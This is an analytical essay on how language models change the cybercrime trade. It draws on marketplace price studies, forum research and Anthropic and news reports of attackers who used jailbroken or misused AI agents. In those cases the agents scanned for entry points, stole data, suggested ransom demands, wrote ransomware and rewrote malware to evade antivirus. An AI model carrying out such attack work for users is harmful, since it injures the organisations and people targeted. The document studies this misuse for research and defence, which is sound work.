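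Goods and services meant for other offenders brought in about $8.5 million. Malware, remote-control programs, malicious phone apps and exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) earned $104,000 of this, just over 1%. More than five years before ChatGPT's release, the median malware listing cost $5.45. About 93% of the revenue came from a category that the researchers call cash-out. This was largely stolen card details and logins for banks and PayPal, which buyers could use to commit fraud, rather than money-laundering services.

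Marketplace sales probably understate the trade in code. Strangers can easily trade standard goods on the marketplaces, but van Wegberg and colleagues expected complex or customised malware to be sold privately, or never to leave the group that wrote it. Subscriptions and affiliate programmes don't suit these sites either. The FBI estimated that ransomware took in over $1 billion in 2016, while sales to other offenders on the marketplaces came to around $2 million that year. The researchers take the gap as a sign that critical steps were still hard to outsource, but ransomware groups may also have bought what they needed elsewhere.

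Garg and Dev expect criminal groups to use models to answer victims' questions instead of paying others to do it. Van Wegberg and colleagues searched all the listings for this kind of customer support and found nobody selling it. If groups were already doing the work themselves, a model would save them labour without taking business from any supplier.

Guides to subjects such as scamming and "making money" earned $2.6 million, about 25 times as much as the malicious software. Language models may take less of this trade than their ability to write a guide to almost anything and answer questions about it suggests. When Hilt and Fuentes looked at English-language forums in 2024, people were already sharing many such methods for free. Anyone still paying was presumably hoping for a method that few others knew, which a model is unlikely to supply.

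### What people advertised on an open forum

In *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (2021), Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán used a classifier to sort 1.1 million opening posts from the market section of Hack Forums, dating from November 2007 to December 2018. They counted an offer as a service only if the seller rented something out, did a job for the customer, or kept supporting a product after selling it. Nearly 16% of the posts were about services, 3% were about products such as malware, and 40% were about accounts for games, social media and other websites.

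Three services made up more than 60% of the offers: botnets (networks of hijacked computers), fake followers and other ways of inflating a reputation, and traffic, which includes attacks that flood a website until it stops working. All three depend on controlling large numbers of machines or accounts. A model could write some of the software that runs these services, but customers are paying for the machines and accounts.

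The share of posts about services held steady for 11 years, contrary to the common view that services were taking over cybercrime. The researchers also found only nine of the 28 kinds of service described in earlier work, but their method could have missed less common ones. They trained the classifier on examples from a sample of about 1% of the posts and dropped any kind of service with fewer than five examples. A kind of service advertised 300 times would have appeared in the sample about three times, so it would have been left out of the results.

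The study reveals little about hired coders because it groups posts about coding under "other", along with e-books and cinema tickets. In its category for hiring a hacker, more than 70% of the posts came from would-be customers, who wanted either a program, such as cheats for a game, or a task done, such as getting the password to an Instagram account.

Hardly anyone advertised money laundering or the recruitment of money mules, possibly because people arranged this step, the scarcest one, in private. In every category of service, at least half of the sellers asked buyers to continue by private message or on a messaging app.

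Other research suggests that much of the work behind these services is routine. Collier and Clayton, for example, describe low-paid contractors who maintain criminal servers. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* that many cybercrime tasks look just like legitimate IT work. They used a language model to label about 121,000 opening posts written between January 2015 and May 2016 on Nulled, a forum whose database leaked. The model labelled 26% as criminal, 30% as harmless and 41% as "grey", meaning that the post might help somebody commit a crime but didn't clearly break the law.

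There is little reason for a mainstream model's safeguards to block a grey request, so a large grey area would limit how much they can prevent. But the grey label isn't specific to IT work. The researchers' two printed examples of grey posts are both about user accounts, one of them for a game. In a test on 100 posts, the model's labels matched the researchers' 83% of the time.

### Prices that depend on the victim

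Installing the same malware can cost very different amounts depending on whose computer it reaches. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes sellers who infect computers and charge others to install malware on them. Buyers paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain, and less than $10 per thousand outside those countries and the rest of Europe. Infecting a computer takes much the same code everywhere, so most of the difference must come from what the buyer can steal.

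Access to hacked companies works in the same way. In 2024 Hilt and Fuentes found that access to companies with a billion dollars in revenue sold for about $20,000 or more, while access to companies with revenue of $1 million to $5 million cost less than $1,000. A model that takes over some of an initial access broker's sorting should narrow the broker's margin. But the ransomware affiliate who buys the access won't necessarily get the saving. If the people who steal the logins can also sort them with little effort, they will recognise the valuable ones and charge more for them.

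Website defences can also determine the price. Thomas and colleagues report that the price of a thousand fake Google accounts rose from roughly $30 to about $500 after Google began asking new users to verify a phone number. Buyers were therefore paying about $470 for getting past the check, which sellers did mainly with cheap SIM cards bought in bulk. A language model can fill in the registration form, but sellers would still need phone numbers to receive the text messages.

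### Software that needs constant renewal

When offenders rent software, the code seems to be a small part of the price. In 2024 some stealers circulated for free, and one seller offered another stealer's source code for $500. Yet a stealer with a good range of features rented for $250 to $1,000 a month. Customers who rent also get tools for analysing the stolen data, and someone else maintains the program.

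Lifetime licences for the malware on Hilt and Fuentes's list cost only about two to eight months' rent. One crypter cost $70 a month or $150 for life, and one stealer cost $200 a month or $1,500 for life. Prices are this low either because customers doubt that the seller will still be updating the program a year later or because sellers want the money before they disappear, and in both cases the code is worth little without the updates.

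An earlier attempt to replace cheap labour with software failed because the software cost too much to update. Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, to stop programs from opening accounts. According to Thomas and colleagues, one seller's software solved 25 to 30% of Hotmail's puzzles and about half of Yahoo's. Services that passed the puzzles to workers in countries such as India and Vietnam got more than 98% right and charged as little as $1 per thousand. Websites kept changing their puzzles, and rewriting the software each time cost more than paying the workers.

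A language model might avoid this problem if it could cope with a new puzzle or antivirus update without anyone rewriting it. Upkeep is therefore the part of the price that better models could change most. Hughes and colleagues found no credible example of a model doing this up to the end of 2025, but changing malware so that antivirus software doesn't detect it is repetitive programming, which models have been getting better at. A customer who could do that work with a model would have little reason to keep subscribing.

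Prices have already fallen for one service that consists almost entirely of text. Thomas and colleagues report that freelancers charged $2 to $4 for an English article for spam websites. In 2024, Hilt and Fuentes found AI-written articles on sale for $0.40 to $0.50 each. The comparison is rough, because the quality may differ and Chinese articles already cost only $0.25 in the earlier research. Since articles were still on sale in 2024, at least some sellers expected customers to pay for articles that a chatbot could write for them.

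### A share of the takings

Sellers who move money usually charge a percentage. In 2024 mixers took between 0.5% and 5%, and people who exchanged bitcoin for gift cards kept 10 to 30%. A model can explain how such an exchange works, but it can't act as the other party.

Some software sellers also charge a percentage. The voice-phishing platform ATHR takes a commission on top of its fee, and the Qilin ransomware platform kept 15 to 20% of each ransom in 2025. On a ransom of $1 million, Qilin's share would be $150,000 to $200,000. By comparison, one seller listed the source code of a well-known ransomware strain for $2,000. The two programs may differ in quality, but code can hardly explain a gap that large. Qilin's affiliates are also paying for services such as the web portal and the leak site.

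The share of an offender's costs that goes to software depends on how much he steals and how he gets paid. Suppose he pays $250 for a month of a stealer, $70 for a crypter, $100 for bulletproof hosting and $50 for proxies. If he steals $10,000 and loses 20% of it cashing out, his costs are $2,470, and the stealer and crypter account for 13%. If he steals $100,000 with the same tools, they account for less than 2%.

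If an offender steals cryptocurrency and pays a mixer only 2% to launder it, rented software makes up 48% of his costs when he steals $10,000 and 13% when he steals $100,000. A language model that replaced the software could cut his costs by at most these percentages, before counting the cost of the model. Small offenders who collect cryptocurrency could therefore save the largest share of their costs by doing without rented software, and large offenders who have to turn bank money into cash could save the smallest.

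### Paying for a seller's reputation

Buyers also pay for some assurance that the goods will work. In *Go See a Specialist?* (2020), Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues tried to predict which cybercrime products would do well on anonymous marketplaces. Differences between the products mattered, but the seller's profile explained more of their success. In the earlier study, just under 10% of the sellers earned 80% of the revenue from goods for other offenders.

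This could mean that buyers pay for trust, or only that reputable sellers have better goods. Stolen card details are a useful test because it is hard for buyers to tell whether a card works before using it. Hilt and Fuentes found that prices, which once tracked a card's credit limit or balance, bore little relation to either in 2024. One shop charged $20 more for a Chinese card that was about to expire than for one with two years left. Sellers known for cards that worked could charge more. Stolen streaming and shopping accounts also cost more when they came with a longer guarantee.

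An offender who makes something with a language model instead of buying it avoids paying extra for a trusted seller. This saving applies only to code and text, because he still has to trust the sellers of anything he can't make.

### What a model can supply

The table sorts the main services by what the customer gets. The prices are from Hilt and Fuentes and date from 2024, before offenders took up coding assistants in large numbers in early 2026. They are only asking prices, and Thomas and colleagues warn that many shops in this trade are scams or wildly overpriced, and that it was still unclear how much criminals bought the services on offer.

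| Service | Asking price in 2024 | What the customer mainly gets | What a model could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for spam websites | $0.40 to $0.50 each | Text | Nearly all of it |
| Crypter | $30 to $99 for a single purchase | Upkeep | Some of the programming |
| Stealer | $24 to $1,000 a month, or free | Upkeep and a control panel | Some of the programming |
| Phishing kit | €600 a month | Code, upkeep and servers | The pages and messages |
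| Bulletproof hosting | From $100 for one domain | Infrastructure | Help with setting it up |
| Access to a hacked company | Under $1,000 to over $20,000 | Access | Help with sorting victims |
| Mixing | 0.5 to 5% of the sum | Cash-out | Almost nothing |
| Bitcoin for gift cards | 10 to 30% of the card's value | Cash-out | Almost nothing |

Some of these categories, such as hosting, are uncertain. One supposedly bulletproof host charged only $13, close to the $10 a month that ordinary hosting costs. That seller may have undercut the others, or may not have intended to ignore complaints. On Hack Forums, more than 70% of the posts about bulletproof hosting came from sellers, so extra demand might not raise the price much.

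Hilt and Fuentes found that prices in 2024 were similar to those in 2015, so they had fallen somewhat after inflation. Access made up half of the threads they counted, compared with 15% for malware and related tools, so code was a small part of both what people advertised and what they charged for. The price lists showed no sign that models had taken much business from malware sellers by then.

### Where people on Dread mention AI

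Sundriyal and colleagues searched Dread for signs of AI at each of the six stages of fraud. They checked 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments by 50,761 accounts for 32 expressions, such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "deepfake". Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.30%) matched. The hacking community, where people discuss technical tools, accounted for 62% of the matches. The community about attacking banks had three matches, and the one about laundering had five.

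The last two communities are much smaller, but size doesn't explain the gap. If people there had mentioned AI as often as people in the hacking community did, there would have been about 67 matches in the bank community and 117 in the laundering one. The matches also started later, in May 2024 in the bank community and in February 2025 in the laundering one, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The pattern fits the prices, since people mention AI most where they discuss tools and least where they need accounts and cash.

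However, counting mentions doesn't measure use. Somebody who writes scam messages with ChatGPT has no need to say so, while somebody who complains about chatbots counts as a match. The list of expressions also doesn't include the word "AI" on its own, so the search must have missed some discussion. Sundriyal and colleagues also left out the boards of individual marketplaces and a general jobs board, where people would be most likely to buy services and hire help.

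The researchers say they collected posts up to January 2026, 38 months after ChatGPT's release, but they calculate monthly rates over 35 months. They report that mentions of AI rose from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. Over 38 months, the second figure would be 26.8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Although 71.6% of the accounts were active at only one stage, this figure can't be used to tell how many working fraudsters stick to one job and buy the rest. Most accounts did very little. Among the 91% that were active at one or two stages, the median account posted or commented twice and was active for less than a day. An account that posts once can only appear at one stage, so the 71.6% includes many accounts with too little activity to show whether their owners specialise.

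Sundriyal and colleagues also conclude that the communities for forged documents, attacks on banks and laundering share fewer members than chance would predict. But they seem to have estimated chance overlap without accounting for the size of each community. They expected the bank community, which had 2,065 users, to share about 890 accounts with the laundering community and about the same number with the hacking community, although laundering had 3,478 users and hacking had 15,025. They counted 259 accounts active in both the bank and laundering communities, while about 141 would be expected if joining one had nothing to do with joining the other.

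By this simpler estimate, people who discussed attacks on banks were more likely than others to discuss laundering. Some of them may be both attacking banks and laundering the money themselves. If so, there is less buying and selling between these stages than the paper suggests, and less trade for language models to replace or increase.

Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud, with a median of four comments. One explanation the researchers offer is that cases differ in where the money came from, which country it is going to and how long the owner can wait. They expect any practical use of AI in the later stages of fraud to appear in this community first. A model can answer questions about laundering at any hour, but a wrong answer could get the asker's account frozen.

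## Whether newcomers can now do without suppliers

Code and text are a small part of what established offenders pay for, but lacking them could still keep a beginner out. A model makes it easier for beginners to enter cybercrime if it does work that they can neither do themselves nor afford to buy. Research on forums mostly finds that beginners still struggled in 2025, but AI companies and security researchers have described individuals who attacked dozens of organisations on their own.

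### What offenders discussed in early 2025

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 threads posted on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Two of the researchers work at universities and the third at Flare, a security company that collects forum posts and supplied the data. About 45% of the threads came from XSS and Exploit, which vet their members, so the sample includes people who would not appear on the open forums in the CrimeBB study.

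The researchers found the threads by querying Flare's search tool, which runs on a language model, about how people discuss AI and its malicious uses. The tool returned 12,707 threads, and the researchers kept about one in 78. They left out threads about sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free tools. The sample therefore shows what people who discussed AI thought of it, but not how many offenders were interested.

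The researchers describe four themes. The most common, with 24.4% of the occurrences they coded, was how to use mainstream models for crime, and about half of that concerned jailbreaks. Products and services built for criminals made up 22.8%. Members also worked out new uses, such as a chatbot that helps a fraudster rehearse a call, or software that suggests arguments to scam call-centre staff during calls. Doubts made up 17.6%: some members thought that AI wrote bad code, some complained that it filled the forums with rubbish, and others worried about what the companies behind the models would tell the police.

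Language models can turn beginners into customers, because some need help choosing and setting up the models. In one thread on Dread, a member who wanted AI models for illegal questions offered $120 an hour, paid through escrow, to anyone who would recommend some and help set them up. At least two others offered their services. Sophos also found forum members asking each other for help with basic set-up.

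Beginners took part in the discussions. The researchers rated about 40% of the threads as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, and 32% as expert. But they rated whole threads, so a beginner's question and an expert's answer in the same thread share one rating.

Members had more success adapting AI to fraud than to malware. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont expects this to continue because organisations increasingly use AI to defend themselves, while individuals have little such protection. He called this assessment very uncertain.

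### Why adoption doesn't follow a smooth curve

Dupont and colleagues compare their findings with Everett Rogers's 1960s theory of how new ideas spread. In this theory, each person hears about the idea, forms an opinion, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then keeps or abandons it. A few people adopt first (2.5%), followed by a larger group whom others respect (13.5%) and then by the majority, so a graph of total adoption over time is S-shaped.

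Dupont and colleagues place criminal AI near the start of this curve in the first half of 2025, when a small core of innovators was still arguing about which tools to use and what for. But they think the theory needs changing to describe cybercrime. Early research on the spread of ideas, in fields such as farming and public health, looked for ways to speed up adoption. In cybercrime, the police and technology companies are trying to slow it down, and offenders also slow each other down by hiding what works and selling things that don't. The researchers suggest the term "change retardants" for these influences, which include rumours, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures.

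An offender may have to go through the stages more than once. If an AI company bans his account or blocks the jailbreak he relied on, he has to choose a tool again. Different parts of the trade can also be at different points on the curve. Sundriyal and colleagues found that, where people on Dread discuss technical tools, posts about AI attracted no more engagement than other posts. They attracted clearly more where people discuss getting hold of stolen data and posts about AI were rare. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI had become routine among people discussing technical tools.

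Some posts in Dupont's sample may come from undercover analysts, and members with a profitable method have reason to keep quiet about it. Companies that run the models can see what their customers ask for, including those who never post.

### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an attacker who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped to choose which files to steal, and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

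This attacker needed few suppliers. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data and did not encrypt any files, so did not need a ransomware platform, which would have taken a share of the ransom. The agent scanned thousands of possible entry points, so the attacker may not have needed an initial access broker either, although one simulated example in the report mentions access details that the attacker already had. The attacker would still need a mixer or an exchange for the Bitcoin. The attacker could also have become a supplier, since the "profit plans" that Claude drew up for each victim included selling the data to other criminals.

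But the attacker was probably not a beginner, since they gave the agent a file of preferred methods and instructions for choosing targets. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might have taken "a team of sophisticated actors" (quoted by OODA Loop), but he was talking about sophisticated attackers. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable offender can work without colleagues, and weaker evidence about people with no experience.

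The other main criminal case in the report involves someone closer to a beginner. This person, based in Britain, had been advertising ransomware on Dread and two other forums since at least January 2025, at $400 for the program, $800 with a control panel, and $1,200 for a crypter. Anthropic believes that the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed it when it went wrong, without Claude. In this case the model replaced a hired coder and created a new seller to compete with existing ones.

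It is hard to say how much competition the seller added, because Anthropic reports the advertisements and prices but no sales figures, and leaked ransomware code was already circulating. The crypter was the most expensive item, at more than ten times the price Hilt and Fuentes found for crypters in 2024. Anthropic banned the account, so the seller would have needed another account or another model to keep renewing the crypter.

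Two smaller cases affect suppliers in opposite ways. A member of XSS used Claude to sort data collected by stealers and to build profiles of the victims, which is part of what an initial access broker does. Another person used Claude Code to connect a shop for stolen cards to three outside services that check whether a card is valid, so the shop sends them more work as it sells more cards.

The strongest evidence that beginners can get a lot out of a model comes from a different kind of fraud. Anthropic found North Koreans using false identities to hold remote programming jobs at Western companies, though they seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. North Korea used to spend years training such workers. The workers using Claude may have done better than the novices on criminal forums because an employer sets small tasks and points out mistakes, help that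 a beginner writing malware alone doesn't get.

### Lone attackers in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that the company closed between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes these cases as the most notable and novel that its investigators found, not as typical ones.

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking attacker targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The attacker used their own scanner to search public software packages for API keys that other people had left exposed, and ran the campaign on those stolen keys for a month at the owners' expense. The attacker also built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from other people's data breaches, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up supporters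 of a political movement by name.

This person seems to have bought almost nothing. But the motive was political, and a hacktivist can do without suppliers more easily than a thief because there is no money to launder and no need to find buyers.

The attackers who wanted money remained more involved in the trade. Anthropic suspects that several belonged to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One, who used the name "frkoo", ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for login details that developers had left inside. The same person ran a Telegram shop selling stolen card records, and used a victim's AI key to keep working on it. In the formula's terms, a language model that made stealing easier also increased the supply of stolen goods.

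Another hacker, a Russian speaker who had stolen data from hotel booking and payment companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The hacker's software used residential proxies and commercial CAPTCHA-solving services to open accounts in bulk. Such automation increases demand for proxies and CAPTCHA solving, because each new account requires solving another CAPTCHA.

A state espionage case may matter more to crypter sellers than any of the criminal cases. Anthropic describes a Russian group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they didn't. Crypter customers pay for this upkeep, and the CrimeBB study found no model doing it by the end of 2025. The Russian group is skilled and well organised, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But Anthropic also found ordinary criminals using free software that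 automates many steps of an attack, and similar software could automate this step for them too.

In Anthropic's cases, the human attackers still chose the targets, decided how to profit from what they stole, and checked the results.

### Cases from the news in late 2026

In November 2026, the security company SOCRadar published the clearest case of an unskilled attacker, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*. A French speaker with little technical skill spent nine days directing a jailbroken agent against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. He typed 1,801 instructions in misspelled French, and the agent wrote the scanning tools, the attacks and the scripts that copied the data.

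That is 200 orders a day, or one every three or four minutes if he worked 12 hours a day. The agent made up for his lack of skill but still took up his time. It also didn't keep him safe, because he left his orders and 10 GB of stolen data on a server that anyone could open. In one order, he asked for 13 files of 1,000 complete records each, with bank account numbers. Files of equal size look like goods for sale. If they were, he was about to become a supplier of stolen data.

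Another attacker, a Chinese speaker, reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is about $50 per website, which seems to be the source of the $50 in the headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). In 2024, sellers asked several hundred dollars or more for access to a small company. A hacked website is usually worth less than access to a company's internal network, but an attacker who spends $50 on each website could sell even poor access at a profit.

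Some attackers can use a ready-made tool instead of building one. Artex is an open-source AI program that security teams use to test their own defences, and TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reports that criminals are using it to break into networks in under three hours. In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, Artex took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and sharing code, in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Attackers who use Artex still depend on a supplier, but the supplier charges nothing.

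Google's researchers described an attack in which an AI framework did nearly all the work of building and running a campaign that stole thousands of logins in under six hours (IBTimes UK, *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*, 2026). Stolen logins are among the cheapest goods in the trade, and attacks like this one would make them cheaper.

The table compares the six cases with enough available detail to separate what an attacker did with a model from what came from other people.

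| Attacker | Work done with a model | Still needed from others | Became a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortionist, 2025 | Break-ins, theft, ransom notes | A way to cash out Bitcoin | Possibly; selling data was one of the plans |
| Ransomware seller in Britain, 2025 | Ransomware and a crypter | Forums to advertise on | Yes |
| Political hacktivist, 2026 | Break-ins and a search engine | Stolen AI keys and other people's leaked data | No; published the data |
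| Card-shop owner "frkoo", 2026 | Searching apps for logins, building the shop | Rented servers and Telegram | Yes |
| Thief of hotel data, 2026 | Break-ins and bulk account creation | Proxies and CAPTCHA-solvers | Possibly; sought a ransom or a buyer |
| French speaker with little skill, 2026 | Nearly all the technical work | A way to profit from the data | Probably intended to |

Of the six, only the ransomware seller and the low-skilled French speaker clearly could not have done the technical work themselves. Most of the six sold something to other offenders or had reason to. Newcomers who no longer need a coder will probably still need the trade as a place to sell. If there are many of them, stolen data should get cheaper and cash-out services more expensive.

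### What 832 banned accounts have in common

Individual cases can't show whether such attackers are becoming more common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study scored each account's risk by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

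They also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. This seems to suggest that beginners now get as much from a model as experts do.

However, the sample can't support that conclusion. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and an attack doesn't have to succeed to score highly. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so they probably left out beginners who tried a few prompts and gave up. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

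Most of the 832 accounts used Claude for preparation, including 69% that used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. In the second half of the year, however, tool development and phishing became less common, while listing a network's accounts and automatically copying data out, which usually follow a break-in, became more common. A model that writes malware competes with hired coders and kit sellers, while one that works inside a network competes with the affiliates who carry out attacks. A beginner who can do an affiliate's job has less need to join a platform.

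### Did crime rise when ChatGPT came out?

If language models had let in large numbers of newcomers, reports of crime might have risen after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looked for such a rise in public reports from AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse. It used 464 million AbuseIPDB reports of internet addresses involved in attacks or spam, from January 2022 to October 2023, and 281,115 Chainabuse reports of cryptocurrency scams, from January 2021 to October 2023.

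They fitted one straight line to the weekly counts before the release and another to the counts after it, then measured the jump between the lines and the change in slope. Weekly reports to AbuseIPDB jumped by about 1.12 million, to roughly 24% above the earlier trend. Weekly reports to Chainabuse jumped by about 722, to roughly three-quarters above the earlier trend.

The jump on AbuseIPDB may not have lasted. Afterwards, the count fell by a further 16,670 each week relative to the earlier trend. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial, but over the 48 weeks to the end of the data it adds up to 800,000, or more than 70% of the jump. The estimate is too imprecise to be sure that the decline was real.

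Scam reports on Chainabuse kept growing faster after the release, by about ten extra reports a week. When the analysis accounted for the price of Bitcoin and for the tendency of one week's count to resemble the last, the jump was still statistically significant, but the faster growth was not.

The main problem is that a before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which cost many customers money and made them more alert to fraud. Luu and Samuel point out that a control series would help rule out such explanations, but they don't use one. A suitable control is hard to find, because it would have to be a count that other events could have affected but ChatGPT could not. Luu and Samuel could more easily have run the same method on other dates.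 If it also found a jump in an ordinary week in June, the jump in November would be weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

Both websites also count reports, not crimes. Companies can set up their security systems to send reports to AbuseIPDB automatically, and a few large companies doing so could raise the total without any increase in attacks. Offenders also needed time to hear about ChatGPT, try it and find a use for it, so its effect should have built up over months. A sudden jump at its release fits better with a change in who was reporting.

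Luu and Samuel warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution". Even if ChatGPT caused the whole increase, the reports don't show whether newcomers or established offenders were responsible, or what they bought. Some of the addresses on AbuseIPDB probably belong to hijacked computers that botnet sellers rent out, so more reports could mean that these sellers had gained customers.

### How the averages and the striking cases fit together

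The forum studies describe what most people experience, while AI companies and news organisations describe the people who stand out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a forum's 10,000 members could each use an agent to attack 50 organisations. Together they would attack 2,500 organisations, enough to fill security companies' reports for years, but nothing would have changed for the other 99.5% of members. A researcher who read 300 threads at random would have more than a one in five chance of finding nothing by any of the 50, even if those 50 posted as often as everybody else.

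The two kinds of evidence also measure success differently. A company counts the organisations an attacker got into, whereas forum members mostly care whether they made money. If the French speaker never sold the data, he could appear as an alarming success in a security report and a disappointed beginner on a forum. Anthropic similarly writes that autonomous attacks cut the attacker's costs but leave the possible rewards largely unchanged.

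Everyone who publishes these cases stands to gain from them. Anthropic's reports make its models look powerful and its investigators look effective, and SOCRadar sells protection. Anthropic also has to guess an attacker's skill from the prompts, and an experienced programmer in a hurry may write like a beginner. But the cases are hard to dismiss, because the French speaker's orders and Anthropic's records of what its model did are better evidence than a forum member's boast.

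The evidence also comes from different periods, and the models changed a great deal between them. Luu and Samuel's data end in October 2023, when the models could do little without constant supervision. Dupont's threads end in July 2025, about six months before Hughes and colleagues saw large numbers of forum members take up improved versions of Claude. When Dupont's paper came out in February 2026, its description of an "experimental curiosity" stage was already out of date for coding. Anthropic's latest criminal cases run to August 2026, but the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos.

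A forum member's complaint in 2025 that AI writes broken malware is poor evidence of what a beginner could do at the end of 2026. The finding that newcomers need somebody to buy stolen data or move the money should hold for longer, because better code doesn't remove that need. The finding could still weaken if more newcomers turn to extortion, in which the victim pays and no other buyer is needed.

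## Models sold under criminal brands

Security companies often treat criminal-branded models as proof that AI has become an ordinary part of the cybercrime trade, but many forum members call the models scams. The disagreement began with WormGPT, which went on sale in 2023.

### WormGPT's six weeks on sale

A member of Hack Forums who called himself "Last" announced WormGPT on 28 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Krebs on Security (2023) interviewed him and found that he was a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had sold cybercrime products before WormGPT. He had put a stealer on sale on the same forum in August 2022, and had also sold a service for malware sellers that stops their customers from copying the malware.

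SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) traces WormGPT to GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021, which Last said he had trained further on malware code and phishing templates. SOCRadar puts the price at €60 to €100 a month, with a private version for several thousand, while Krebs saw licences for €500 to €5,000. Last told Krebs that about 200 customers had paid.

In an interview, WormGPT's seller said it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, except that his dataset was large. After more than a hundred news outlets covered the product, he began adding restrictions. He blocked questions about ransomware and financial crime and was working on blocking fake business emails, so the chatbot now refused some of the tasks people had bought it for. On the forums, he was still promising malware that almost no antivirus program would detect.

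He closed WormGPT on 8 August. In his closing notice, quoted in Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, he called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. One customer complained that his licence had stopped working, and members of two forums said it was a scam. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a review describing WormGPT as an old, cheap version of ChatGPT with the same restrictions. The day after the closure, another seller was advertising a replacement called Evil-GPT for $10.

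### What WormGPT earned

Researchers could trace some payments for WormGPT because Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions are public. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address used for WormGPT, and counted 84 payments to them between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They valued the payments at $28,325, with $26,783 for 0.2414 bitcoin and $1,542 for 2.41 ether.

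The dollar amounts can't be right, because they would make a bitcoin worth about $111,000 at a time when it traded at around $25,000 to $30,000. They look like the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in the autumn of 2023. At those prices, the coins that WormGPT received were worth about $10,200, or $121 per payment, which is close to the monthly price of €109 that the researchers list.

If 200 customers had each paid for one month, WormGPT would have brought in nearly €22,000. Either Last had other ways of collecting money or he exaggerated. The final payment arrived five weeks after he closed the service, presumably from someone who hadn't heard about the closure, unless he had quietly kept selling. The sales website was still online in June 2024.

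Whichever total is right, it is far less than the Qilin ransomware platform would earn from a single ransom of $1 million.

### The Malla study

Lin and colleagues published the first systematic study of malicious applications of language models. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings dated from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. Only 25 of the listings offered a malicious chatbot, and these advertised 14 products from 11 sellers.

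The paper's headline figure of 212 products is much higher because it includes 198 free chatbots. The researchers found these on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can publish a chatbot that runs on an existing model.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial products, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do and refused to sell. Three failures in ten payments is a high rate of fraud, though ten payments are too few for a reliable estimate. At that rate, buyers would pay an average of $143 for each $100 product they received, whether or not it was any good.

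Most of the sellers charged a monthly fee of about $65 to $199. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were cheaper than ordinary malware, but their only example of ordinary malware is a computer worm, a finished program on sale for a single payment of $399. Three months of BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive chatbot, cost $597, and the customer still had to turn its answers into something that worked. Hilt and Fuentes found information-stealing malware for rent from $24 a month in 2024, so the chatbots were not clearly cheaper than ordinary malware.

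### Whose models they were

To identify the model behind each product, the researchers read the product's source code where they could and otherwise examined the data it exchanged with its server. For three products, they also trained a program on 15,114 answers from six candidate models to recognise which model had written an answer. In tests, the program was right about 87% of the time.

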